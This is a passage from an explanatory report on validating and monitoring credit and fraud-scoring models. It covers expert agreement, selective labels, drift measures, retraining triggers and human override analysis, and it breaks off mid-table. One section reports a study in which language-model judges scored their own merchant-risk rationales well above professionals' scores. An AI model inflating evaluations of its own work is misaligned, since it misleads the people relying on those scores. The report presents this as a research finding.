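The correction matters most when risky cases are rare. If each expert marked only 20 of the 200 cases as risky, and they never marked the same one, they would still agree on 160 safe cases. The agreement rate would again be 80%, even though the experts had no shared idea of what a risky case looks like. Chance agreement would be 82%, making kappa about −0.11. Because kappa depends on how common the labels are, values from different sets of cases aren't directly comparable.

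At a kappa of 0.47, a model's test result depends a good deal on whose labels the developer uses. If A's labels are the standard, B, a competent professional, scores 80% and finds only 30 of the 50 cases A labeled risky. A model that scores 80% agrees with A as often as B does. A model that scores 95% may have learned A's habits as well as A's knowledge.

Mistakes in the experts' labels also limit the score a perfect model could get. If two experts are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, an agreement rate of 80% implies that each is right about 89% of the time. A model that never made a mistake would then score only about 89% against either expert's labels. However, the experts' mistakes may not be independent. If both wrongly distrust self-employed applicants, they will make the same mistakes about them, and kappa will go up.

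Dropping the 40 disputed cases makes the test easier. Suppose a third expert settles them, and a model gets 95% of the undisputed cases right but only 60% of the disputed ones. Its accuracy on all 200 cases is 88%. A developer who had dropped the disputed cases would have reported 95%, even though the lender most needs help with those cases. It is better to report the two results separately. Disagreement can also show that the instructions are vague. One expert may be using "risky" to mean likely to default, and the other to mean likely to pay late.

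### Experts and language models as judges

Expert time is expensive, so some companies use language models to judge other models' written reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work at Visa, tested this on merchant risk in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*. Card networks sort merchants into more than 800 categories, some of which produce far more fraud and disputed payments than others. The researchers gave five language models from 2025 the category names but no transaction data. They asked each model to describe five levels of risk, from very low to very high, and to name three merchant categories at each level.

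Each model then scored all five sets of rationales, including its own, on accuracy, clarity, consistency, completeness and practical use. The researchers repeated every scoring ten times. They also gave the rationales, without the models' names, to 26 professionals from a global payment network, who scored them on the same criteria using a ten-point scale. On average, the models' scores were 0.46 points higher than the professionals'. When the models were not told which model had written each rationale, the gap was only slightly smaller, at 0.43 points.

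As a further check, the researchers ranked the merchant categories by risk from four years of payment data on fraud, disputed payments and refunds. They compared that ranking with each model's risk levels using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Author of the rationales | Professionals' score | Model's score for itself | Correlation with payment data |
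|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8.88 | 9.08 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.81 | 8.80 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.20 | 9.34 | 0.69 |
| Grok 4 | 8.05 | 9.08 | 0.61 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 7.73 | 8.52 | 0.49 |

With a pass mark of 8.5, two of the five models would have passed on the professionals' scores, but all five would have passed on the scores they gave themselves. Gemini's self-score was the highest, more than a point above the professionals' score for it. A bank that uses a language model as a judge should therefore compare some of its scores with people's, and should not use a model to score its own output.

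The professionals' scores weren't a reliable guide to how well a model's risk levels matched the payment data either. The professionals rated GPT-5.1 almost as highly as Claude, but its risk levels matched the data less well than Gemini's or Grok's. Wang and colleagues treat the three kinds of evidence as confirming one another, which seems to overstate their agreement slightly. The professionals judged how good an explanation was, and a clear, complete explanation can accompany a wrong risk level. But each correlation rests on only 15 categories, so the differences between the models could be chance. Some models also placed merchants with low measured risk in the "very high" group. The researchers concluded that people should continue to oversee such systems, with regular checks against transaction data.

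### The applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

Payment data exist for every merchant category in that study. A lender, by contrast, has selective labels, with no outcomes for refused applicants. Suppose that before it adopted the model described earlier, the hypothetical lender used an older and less accurate one. That model also approved 7,000 of 10,000 applicants a month:

| | Applicants | Would default | Default rate |
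|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 7,000 | 350 | 5% |
| Refused | 3,000 | 450 | 15% |
| All | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |

A developer who uses the lender's records to build and test a new model will see a default rate of 5%, although 8% of the people who apply would default. Holding back some of the loans for a test doesn't correct this, because those also come from the 7,000 that the lender approved. The model could do well in the test and still badly misjudge applicants unlike anyone the lender has approved.

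Courts have the same problem, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a hearing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that researchers who validate court tools often give too little attention to how the observed outcomes came about.

The most direct repair is to lend to some of the people the model would refuse. If the lender approves 150 of the 3,000 at random, it should expect 22 or 23 defaults. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one random sample to another, is

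√(0.15 × 0.85 / 150) ≈ 0.029

or about three percentage points, so the estimated default rate will usually fall between 9% and 21%. That is vague, but refused applicants are only 30% of the total. The estimate for all applicants, 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% = 8%, has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

At the costs given earlier, the 150 loans lose the lender €48,750 on average. Halving the standard error would take 600 loans and cost €195,000. The lender also has to wait for the outcomes, and the borrowers who default are left with debts and damaged credit records. In a bail court, a lottery that released people a judge considered dangerous would be very hard to defend.

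### Using lenient decision-makers

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method that uses differences in leniency among judges or loan officers, so it doesn't require choosing at random whom to approve.

Suppose the lender sends 1,000 applications at random to each of two officers. The strict officer approves 700, of whom 35 default. The lenient officer approves 800, of whom 48 default. To find out how a new model would do if it approved 700, the developer takes the lenient officer's 800 loans and removes the 100 that the model scores as riskiest. If 20 of those 100 defaulted, 28 defaults remain among the other 700. The developer can compare these 28 with the strict officer's 35 because the lenient officer made all 700 loans, so their outcomes are known. With so few defaults, the difference could easily be due to chance, so a real test would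 need many more applications.

The researchers called this method "contraction", since it shrinks the lenient officer's set of approvals. It works only if the two officers receive similar applicants. If the lenient one handles a wealthier district, the comparison means little. The method also can't test an approval rate higher than the lenient officer's, which is 80% here. And it treats all 200 applicants this officer refused as if the model would refuse them too. If the model would have approved 50 of them, nobody knows how those 50 would have turned out.

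### Guessing the missing outcomes

Many lenders use a cheaper approach, reject inference, which estimates whether refused applicants would have repaid from the behaviour of approved ones. In a simple version, developers fit a model to the approved loans, use it to predict an outcome for each refused applicant, add these predictions to the data and refit the model.

Reject inference assumes that two applicants with the same recorded features are equally likely to default, even if the lender approved one and refused the other. Suppose 500 applicants look the same on file. Analysts approve 400, of whom 32 default, and refuse 100. Reject inference will give the refused applicants the same 8% default rate as the approved ones. But the analysts may have refused those 100 because of things they heard on the phone, and the true rate may be 20%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give examples of such private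 information in court, where a judge may notice remorse or a gang tattoo that is missing from the model's data.

Some lenders allow for this by multiplying the estimate by a factor such as 1.5, but they can't use the approved loans to check whether that factor is right. Credit-bureau records are more useful because they can include refused applicants' repayment history with other lenders. However, they cover only applicants who borrowed elsewhere, possibly on different terms.

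If the lender sticks strictly to its threshold, it may have approved no applicants who resemble those it refused. Developers then have to extend a pattern found among safe borrowers to people with much higher risk scores. Reject inference also has few comparable loans to work from if lenders have mostly turned away applicants with little credit history. About a quarter of US adults have little or no traditional credit history, according to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the American nonprofit drafted with a group of banks. In 2020, around 12.5% had too little to receive the most common credit scores.

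Reject inference is reasonable when approvals depended only on recorded facts and some applicants of every kind got loans. When analysts made many of the decisions, even a small random sample of refused applicants is better evidence than reject inference.

### Running the model silently

Before switching models, a lender can run the new one alongside its existing process without showing anyone the scores. Engineers often call this shadow mode. It can reveal practical faults that tests on old data miss. For instance, the test data might include a credit-bureau entry for every applicant, but in live use the entry might arrive a day after the decision. Because nobody acts on the scores, they can't start a feedback loop.

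Suppose the hypothetical lender silently runs its new model for a month beside the older one. Each would approve 7,000 applicants, but not the same 7,000:

| | Applicants | Would default | Will the lender see the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 6,000 | 220 | Yes |
| Only the older model approves | 1,000 | 130 | Yes |
| Only the new model approves | 1,000 | 60 | No |
| Both refuse | 2,000 | 390 | No |

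The new model would reduce defaults from 350 to 280, but the lender can't learn this from the silent run. It will eventually learn that 13% of the people the new model would drop defaulted. To know whether switching helps, it also needs the default rate of the 1,000 people the new model would add, which it can't observe because it refused all of them under the older model.

The random trial can now be much cheaper. If the lender approves 150 of those 1,000 at random, it should see about nine defaults, a rate of 6% with a standard error of about two points, which is precise enough to distinguish 6% from 13%. At a 6% default rate these loans make money, so the trial would earn about €25,500 on average instead of losing €48,750. The lender would learn nothing about the 2,000 applicants whom both models refuse, but it doesn't need that information to choose between them.

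The Federal Reserve and OCC recommended a similar comparison, "parallel outcomes analysis", in which a bank checks the forecasts of an old model and its adjusted version against actual outcomes. They also distinguished a test on held-out data from back-testing, which compares forecasts with outcomes from a period that developers did not use to build the model. If a bank holds out a random tenth of last year's loans, it tests the model on loans from the same economy as those used to build it. If unemployment rises this year, the bank needs this year's loans to check whether the model's forecasts are still accurate.

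The lender also can't learn from silent running how staff will respond to the scores, because staff never see them. FinRegLab makes a related point about testing a scoring model by itself: fixed rules and human evaluation may limit or override the model's effect, as the analysts can on the yellow-light desk. To find out how analysts use a score, the lender needs a trial in which some of them see it and others don't.

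### Independent validation in banking

The people who build a model usually want the bank to use it, which makes them poor judges of whether it is ready. Banks therefore ask other staff or outside specialists to validate it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC described "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. For example, a validator needs enough skill to spot the problem with newly self-employed borrowers and enough authority to delay the launch, and it helps if her bonus doesn't depend on the launch date.

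Staff who use the model are not a substitute for experts in testing it. The supervisors observed that users seldom challenge results that benefit them. For example, a sales team that earns commission on each loan will complain if the model refuses too many applicants, but probably not if it approves too many.

American banks worked under the 2011 text, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, for 15 years. It is no longer in force. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with new guidance, which the central bank issued as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of effective challenge but is less prescriptive about how banks achieve it:

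| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates | Generally people who neither build nor use the model and have no stake in the result | People with enough expertise, independence and standing; rigour counts for more than organisational structure |
| Use before validation is complete | When validation isn't feasible, for example because data are scarce, with other controls in place | When circumstances such as an urgent business need require it, with attention to limitations and suitable controls |
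| Later reviews | At least once a year | As often as the model and its use require |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods, including those with judgement as an input | Complex quantitative methods, but not simple arithmetic or fixed rules without a statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |

The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

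A bank now has more freedom to match its checks to a model's risk, and a small, stable model may not need a full review every year. But a bank could use "urgent business need" as an excuse to launch a model first and test it later. The model would then affect applicants and shape the lender's future data before an independent reviewer had finished checking it.

The April guidance covers ordinary machine-learning models but leaves out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The OCC addressed these on 4 November 2026 in a framework for its bank examiners, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is misleading because the agency now uses "super intelligence" for what it previously called artificial intelligence, as Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains. The law firm adds that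 the framework is aimed at generative and autonomous systems, not at the traditional models covered by earlier guidance.

National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that the OCC thinks conventional validation may not be enough when a system's output varies, the system changes often or it relies on another company's model. The agency encourages banks to test whether a system invents facts, how it handles hostile inputs and whether it responds differently to similar prompts. It also warns banks not to count a person's approval as a safeguard if the person does little more than click a button. The reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject the system's output or stop the system.

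## Keeping the risk profile up to date

Validation tests a model on past cases, and its findings start to go out of date as soon as the lender begins using the model. The information on file about each customer also goes out of date. Vendors offer "dynamic" risk profiles to fix this, but the term can mean an updated estimate of the customer's risk or of the model's, and updating one does not update the other.

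### The customer's profile and the model's

Suppose a card customer had a 3% risk of default when she applied. This month she paid late and used most of her credit limit, and the software now puts her risk at 9%. Her risk profile has changed, although the formula hasn't. FinRegLab calls this kind of software a behavioural scoring model. Lenders may respond to a worse score by cutting the card limit, changing the terms or closing the account. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes how major lenders also rescore every customer each month to work out how much to set aside for bad loans. This often means calculating millions of new scores.

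The model's own profile estimates how far staff can trust its scores. It might show that 14% of the customers to whom the model gave a default risk of about 9% last year went on to default. Rescoring customers every night does not change that figure.

| | Model checked recently | Model not checked for years |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer's data fresh** | Yesterday's payments, and a formula that matches recent defaults | Yesterday's payments, and a formula from before a recession |
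| **Customer's data old** | A sound formula, and an income figure from three years ago | An old income figure and an old formula |

Fresh payments in an outdated formula are easy to mistake for a current risk profile, because the number on the screen keeps moving.

### Kinds of drift

Drift can be a change in who applies or in how applicants' features relate to default. A change in how the lender's data sources record something looks much like drift but needs a different fix.

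| What changed | Example | How the lender can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of applicants | An advertising campaign attracts students | Compare the shares of applicants in each band with earlier shares |
| The link between features and default | Higher living costs make the same debts harder to repay | Compare predicted defaults with actual ones |
| The way a feature is recorded | A credit bureau starts counting enquiries differently | Trace the data back to their source |

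Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example of a recording problem in which a model treats anyone with more than two credit enquiries in two months as high-risk. A new lender then enters the market and checks the whole population for marketing, which adds an enquiry to everybody's file. Many people's scores get worse although nobody has become less likely to repay.

Drift also varies in timing. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) distinguishes abrupt drift, such as a fraud method that changes overnight, from gradual drift over weeks and recurring drift, such as a seasonal pattern. The best time to retrain depends on which type the lender faces.

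### The population stability index

Banks want some warning before outcomes arrive, so they compare today's applicants with the ones in the data used to build the model. The most widely used measure is the population stability index, or PSI. Analysts divide the scores into bands, make the following calculation for each band and add up the results:

(actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

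Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the lender built its model when 50% of applicants were in the low-risk band, 30% in the medium band and 20% in the high band. The shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
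| **PSI** | | | | | **0.063** |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The lender's PSI of 0.063 therefore counts as no substantial change, even though the number of high-risk applicants has grown by half, from 2,000 to 3,000 of the 10,000 who apply each month. If 2%, 8% and 23% of applicants in the three risk bands would default, the monthly number who would default has risen from 800 to 1,010.

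Du Pisanie and colleagues also discuss a simpler measure, the largest relative change in any band. Here it is 50%, and the lender can set its own alarm level, lower for models whose errors would cost more. The measure overreacts to small bands, since a band that grows from 1% to 1.5% of applicants also gives 50%. One refinement is to leave out bands the lender always refuses, because errors there don't affect its profits. If the lender always refuses the whole high band, the largest remaining change is 20%. But the lender is now turning away 1,000 more people a month, and those applicants have good reason to care whether its scores are right.

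The rule of thumb also doesn't account for the number of applicants. With three bands and only 100 applicants, chance alone would push the PSI above about 0.06 one time in twenty. With 10,000 applicants, that threshold falls to about 0.0006, so the lender's 0.063 is a real change. A significance test does account for sample size, but in a large enough sample it will flag changes that don't matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test gives strong evidence of instability.

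An alarm may have little to do with how well the model performs. In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) trained a model on Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2016. By 2018, the PSI for one feature, the share of available revolving credit that borrowers were using, had reached 0.33. The model still ranked borrowers as well as before, with an AUC of 0.709 in 2017 and 0.711 in 2018. Dasari found that 190 of 428 features in a public card-fraud dataset had shifted without any consistent loss of performance.

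A bank that monitors every feature separately can therefore have its staff investigating changes that hardly affect the scores. FinRegLab reports that some banks now give more weight to the most predictive features, or look for unusual combinations of features. Some also review the reasons they give refused applicants, since a sudden rise in one reason may mean that different kinds of people are applying.

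A low population stability index (PSI) doesn't prove that the model still works. If food and rent become more expensive, applicants may report the same incomes and debts as last year but find it harder to repay. Each band keeps the same share of applicants, so the PSI stays near zero while defaults rise.

### Calibration over time

A lender has to wait for outcomes to find out whether customers given a 5% risk of default still default at that rate. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank expects five defaults among 100 new customers over 12 months, and can't check the figure until the 12 months are over. A hundred customers are also too few to test the estimate, because even if the true risk is 5%, chance alone could easily produce anything from one default to nine.

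The lender can get an earlier hint by comparing groups of loans at the same age. Normally, 70 of the loans made in a month default within six months. If 105 of this January's loans default by July, something has probably changed, since the figure would rarely exceed 87 by chance. The eventual total may not also rise by half, though, because borrowers in trouble may just be defaulting sooner.

Tiwari's results show how a model can keep its ranking ability while its probabilities become inaccurate. The default rate fell from 23.1% among the 2017 loans to 15.8% among those from 2018. Tiwari had calibrated the model without using the 2018 outcomes, and its predictions for that year were off by about six percentage points on average. Part of the fall may be an artifact of the data, which include only loans that had already been repaid or written off. Many of the 2018 loans were probably still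 running. A lender that recalibrated only on finished loans could make its model worse.

When a model still ranks applicants correctly, recalibration can be simple. Suppose a recession raises every applicant's odds of default by half, where the odds are p/(1 − p). Someone with a score of 4% now has a true risk of about 5.9%. The lender's break-even risk of 9.1% corresponds to an old score of 6.25%. The lender could correct all the scores and keep its threshold, or leave the scores alone and lower the threshold to 6.25%, and would approve the same people either way.

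The two repairs differ if the lender also uses the probabilities to set interest rates or reserves. Moving the threshold would leave those calculations using risks that are too low. Neither repair is adequate if the recession mainly affects building workers, because the model would then rank them as safer than they are. The lender would need to retrain it, perhaps with a feature for the applicant's industry.

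Hospitals sometimes use a substitute when the real outcome takes a long time to arrive. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations monitor and govern models in use. One study describes a registry for models that read medical images. A language model extracts a diagnosis from the radiologist's written report, software compares it with the image model's prediction, and hospital staff can investigate disagreements. This is quicker than waiting to see what happens to the patient, but the language model can misread a report, so staff also have to check the diagnoses it extracts.

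### What to do after an alarm

An alarm gives staff a reason to look into the model, but they still have to choose a response. Software can do part of the work at every step.

| Step | When it makes sense | What software can do | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Before any lasting change | Trace the alarm to a feature or data feed | Knowledge of recent events, such as a new advertising campaign |
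| Move the threshold | The costs of errors or the number of available reviewers have changed | Find thresholds that meet given limits | The limits themselves |
| Recalibrate | The ranking is right but the probabilities are off | Fit new probabilities to the old scores | A judgement on whether the new default rate will last |
| Retrain | Features relate to default in a new way | Refit the model and run standard tests | A choice of which past data still apply |
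| Roll back | A new version has introduced a fault | Restore the previous version | A judgement that the new version caused the problem |
| Stop | Staff can't trust the scores | Switch to fixed rules or manual decisions | Acceptance of the delay and expense |

The wrong step can leave the fault in place. In the credit-enquiry example, rolling back to last year's model wouldn't help if that model uses the same count of enquiries. Retraining at once would mix old and new meanings of "enquiry" in the training data. The lender needs to remove the marketing checks from the count, but someone has to discover them first. According to Nirujan and colleagues, some researchers have built software that traces an alarm back through a map of causes, so that staff can tell a broken data feed from a change in the outside world, though a person still has to draw the map.

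People may also know that a change is temporary. Suppose a government lets borrowers pause their payments for six months. Recorded defaults fall, and automatic recalibration lowers everybody's risk score shortly before the pause ends. A credit officer who knows about the pause can prevent this by leaving those months out of the recalibration data.

Human updating is most useful when a fraud method is too new to have labels. Suppose an investigator hears from a colleague at another bank that callers are posing as bank staff and persuading customers to move their savings to a "safe" account. Customers make these payments themselves, from their own phones, so the model gives the payments low scores. The investigator can write a rule that holds large first payments to newly opened accounts without waiting for labels. She might be wrong about how common the fraud is, so the rule should have an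 expiry date, and someone should count how many fraudulent and how many genuine payments it stops.

A bank has to keep making decisions while it repairs the model. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) puts the delay between detecting drift and installing a corrected model at hours to weeks, and recommends keeping spare reviewers for that period. The hypothetical lender could send 1,500 applications a month to its yellow-light analysts instead of 1,000. That would take 50% more analyst hours, which the lender won't have if it employs only enough analysts for a normal month.

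### Moving thresholds at Wise

*Human-in-the-Loop Threshold Management System for Machine Learning Models*, by the money-transfer company Wise, describes how the company's staff adjust models. Wise uses different fraud thresholds for different groups of customers because risks and legal requirements vary between them. With 20 groups and 400 possible thresholds for each, there are about 10⁵² combinations, too many to compare by hand.

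Staff without technical training enter limits in ordinary business terms, such as the largest daily backlog of suspended transfers the company can handle or the smallest share of fraud the model must catch in a given group. They also choose what to optimise, such as overall cost or the amount of fraud detected. The software finds the best set of thresholds within those limits and shows it beside the current one. Staff can compare several options on past data before putting one into use with a single click. The system records every run with its limits and results.

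People therefore decide which errors matter most, and software does the calculations. Wise says this has cut the time for a model refresh from hours or days to minutes. It doesn't report whether fraud losses or false alarms fell, so its account doesn't show that decisions improved. Adjusting thresholds also can't fix a model that misses a new type of fraud altogether. If the fraudulent payments score no higher than ordinary ones, a threshold low enough to catch them would suspend ordinary customers' transfers too.

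### Do people choose better moments to update?

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) lists five triggers for retraining: a schedule, a fall in performance, a drift alarm, a change in the systems that supply the data, and a manual decision. Researchers have compared several of the automatic triggers.

Dasari ran 3,933 simulations with a limited number of retrainings. In the artificial data, drift began halfway through a stream of 10,000 cases. When the model stayed fixed between retrainings, its average accuracy after the drift was:

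| When the software retrained | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When recent errors passed a limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When a statistical detector found a change in the errors | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a schedule clearly did best under abrupt and gradual drift. It did worse under recurring drift, but that difference could be due to chance. The error limit reacted to random increases in error and used between 66% and 77% of its retrainings before the drift began, while the statistical detector often missed gradual changes. The schedule also did best on Lending Club loans with added drift, at 70.4%, compared with 66.7% for the error limit and 69.2% for the detector.

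Retraining schedules can fail because retraining takes too long. In one setting, training and installing a new model took 520 steps, but the schedule called for a new model every 500. The software couldn't start a retraining while another was in progress, so it skipped every other scheduled retraining.

When Dasari let the model make a small adjustment after every case, the schedule or trigger for full retraining hardly mattered, and even a model that was never fully retrained kept up. But the simulations supplied the correct label immediately after each prediction, which no lender can do for loan defaults. Dasari expects late labels to make the error limit and the detector perform even worse.

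Other experiments had more mixed results. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found that a monitoring system did not beat scheduled retraining under a success rule fixed in advance. The system reacted late when drift damaged the model, but it avoided three unnecessary retrainings when there was no drift. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) reports that its automatic monitoring software recovered faster than scheduled retraining and broke safety limits less often, at moderate cost. The software estimated the current risk of error from a small random sample of delayed labels, then chose a response within a budget.

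None of these experiments included a team of people deciding when to update. A person who knows that the lending rules will change on 1 July could hold back retrainings that an error limit would waste in May, but the simulations didn't test that. Some studies that mention experts use a stand-in. For example, *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) took its "expert" labels from the known answers, so its expert never made a mistake. Nirujan and colleagues found that human oversight received relatively little coverage in the 44 studies they reviewed, and that few showed long-term use in production.

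There is little evidence that human-led updating works better than updating on a schedule or by an automatic trigger. A sensible default is to retrain on a schedule and let staff step in when they know something the data don't yet contain. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) argues that how often to retrain depends on the cost of retraining and the cost of mistakes. FinRegLab reports that banks refit fraud models more often than underwriting models because fraudsters keep changing their methods.

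### Too many adjustments

Frequent human changes can make a system less stable. Suppose a fraud team wants to hold about 400 payments a day, and chance makes the number vary by about 20 either way. One day the software holds 430. The manager raises the threshold enough to hold 30 fewer, although the underlying risk hasn't changed, so the next day's expected number is 370. If she corrects for each day's full deviation, every day's number will include its own random variation plus the correction for the day before. The typical variation grows from 20 to 20 × √2, or about 28.

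The manager can avoid this by waiting for a number that chance would rarely produce, say below 340 or above 460, unless she has separate evidence of a change. Keeping a log will let somebody else notice when she overreacts, though it won't prevent her from doing it.

Frequent changes also make results hard to audit. If the lender moves its threshold six times in a month, that month's default rate mixes the results of several policies. An auditor can separate them only if the lender has stored the model version, score and threshold behind each decision. The lender should also log the date of each change, who made it, why, and the expected effect. Such records are often incomplete. Nirujan and colleagues cite an examination of 85 open-source projects that used tools for fairness, privacy or explainability. The developers mostly logged training results and system performance, and rarely recorded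 how their models performed for different groups.

Tests before release add another safeguard. Some systems in the review automatically block a new version that lacks the required test results, and some apply stricter checks to riskier models. FinRegLab reports that many banks similarly let staff refit a model within set limits without full validation, and define in advance which changes are significant enough to need further checks.

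A compulsory test can hinder the response to a new fraud, because past data contain no examples to test it on. The bank could let an investigator apply a narrow emergency rule immediately, provided she logs it, a colleague reviews it the next day and it expires after two weeks unless someone renews it. To measure the rule's effect, the bank could let through a small random share of the matching payments, but some customers might then lose money to a fraud the bank already suspected.

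## What counts as an improvement

A bank can retrain a model, watch its accuracy rise and still make the same decisions as before, because staff may ignore the scores or follow them in the wrong cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions about risk tools in court, and the same questions apply to a lender:

| Question | What to compare | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the model predict? | Scores with outcomes | Do applicants with a 9% score default about 9% of the time? |
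| Does it predict better than people? | The model's forecasts with those of people working without it | Who identifies more of the future defaulters, the model or the analysts? |
| Do people decide better with it? | Decisions made with the score and decisions made without it | Do analysts who see the score lose less money than analysts who don't? |

Each of these questions needs a separate answer. A model can predict rearrest much better than chance and still do no better than a judge. It can also beat the judge in a direct comparison but leave the rulings unchanged if the judge disregards it.

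It is also hard to compare models with people fairly. A judge has information the model lacks, but may also be tired or react to a defendant's manner. If researchers give the judge and the model the same written file, the judge no longer has that extra information. If they use real court records, the outcomes they can observe depend on what the judges decided, a problem known as selective labels.

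### Better than the person, or better than both

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 loan files, analysts working alone get 150 wrong, the model alone gets 100 wrong, and analysts who see the model's recommendation get 120 wrong. The analysts do better with the model than without it, which is augmentation. But they still make more errors than the model alone, so this is not complementarity, which requires the pair to do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this stricter standard synergy.

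Augmentation is the right test when a person has to decide anyway, for legal, ethical or safety reasons. The lender should then give its analysts the model, since that cuts their errors from 150 to 120. But if the model could decide alone, adding an analyst raises the errors from 100 to 120, and the lender also has to pay the analyst's salary. If accuracy is the goal, only complementarity justifies adding a reviewer to such a model. The lender might still want a reviewer to hear appeals or explain refusals, but it should give that as the reason instead of claiming that review makes the decisions more accurate.

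### Counting overrides

In a yes-or-no decision, every override either mends an error or makes one. The analysts overrode the model in 80 of the 1,000 files. They were right in 30 and wrong in 50:

errors after review = 100 − 30 + 50 = 120

Overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are right, and here only 30 of 80 (37.5%) were. Eighty overrides picked at random would have corrected about eight of the model's errors, so the analysts were nearly four times as good as chance at spotting its mistakes, but they still made the results worse. A manager who hears only about the 30 corrected errors, and not the 50 new ones, will think the review is working.

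Improving the model makes it harder for reviewers to reduce errors further. If developers cut the model's errors from 100 to 50 and analysts still catch 30% of them, the analysts will correct only 15. If they still introduce 50 new errors, the total after review will be 85, compared with 50 for the model alone.

A fuller count also needs the analysts' opinion before they saw the recommendation. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, classify cases by whether the person's first judgement, the model's output and the final decision were right. For the lender, the classification might look like this:

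| Analyst's first view | Model | Final decision | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 790 |
| Right | Wrong | Right (corrective override) | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (analyst gave way) | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (analyst gave way) | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (detrimental override) | 50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40 |

The pair beats the model if corrective overrides outnumber detrimental ones, and here they don't. It beats the analyst if she gives way to good advice more often than to bad, which she does, by 60 to 30. Complementarity requires both. (The two conditions assume that nobody departs from an answer on which analyst and model agree.)

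If the analyst picked the right side in every disagreement, the 40 errors in the last row would remain, because she and the model both made them. Had her mistakes been unrelated to the model's, they would have coincided in only about 15 files. An analyst whose judgments have come to resemble the model's can correct fewer of its errors, even if she is good at her job.

Campagner and colleagues applied their framework to seven clinical case studies. They found that when the software was much more accurate than the clinicians, the clinicians could become less likely to correct it, an effect the paper calls a "dominance trap". Complementarity was still possible with some automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, as long as people and software made different mistakes.

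### When one error costs more than the other

Counting errors treats a missed default and a wrong refusal as equally bad. Say that a missed default costs five times as much. When an analyst refuses an applicant the model would have approved, she saves five units if she is right and loses one if she is wrong. If a share q of these overrides is right, they pay when

5q > 1 − q

which means that more than 1 in 6 must be right. When she approves an applicant the model would have refused, she gains one unit if she is right and loses five if she is wrong. These overrides pay only when more than 5 in 6 are right.

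The lender's 80 overrides might divide like this:

| Override | Right | Wrong | Share right | Share needed | Net gain in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval changed to refusal | 15 | 45 | 25% | 16.7% | 75 − 45 = 30 |
| Refusal changed to approval | 15 | 5 | 75% | 83.3% | 15 − 25 = −10 |
| All | 30 | 50 | 37.5% | | 20 |

The analysts added 20 errors but saved the lender 20 units, because their gains on the type of override they usually got wrong exceeded their losses on the type they usually got right. At €500 a unit, the saving is €10,000, which disappears if reviewing the 1,000 files costs €10 each. The calculation counts only the lender's money, and the 45 people refused by mistake would put a higher cost on a wrong refusal.

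With the ten-to-one costs used earlier for this lender, the required shares become 1 in 11 and 10 in 11. The institution should therefore agree on the costs before it looks at the overrides. Otherwise, it could choose a ratio that makes its reviewers look good. Because of selective labels, it can't fill in the top row from its own records.

### What the experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, software alone and the two together. Many tested several arrangements or measures, giving 370 comparisons in all.

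The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 percentage points.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
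|---|---|---|
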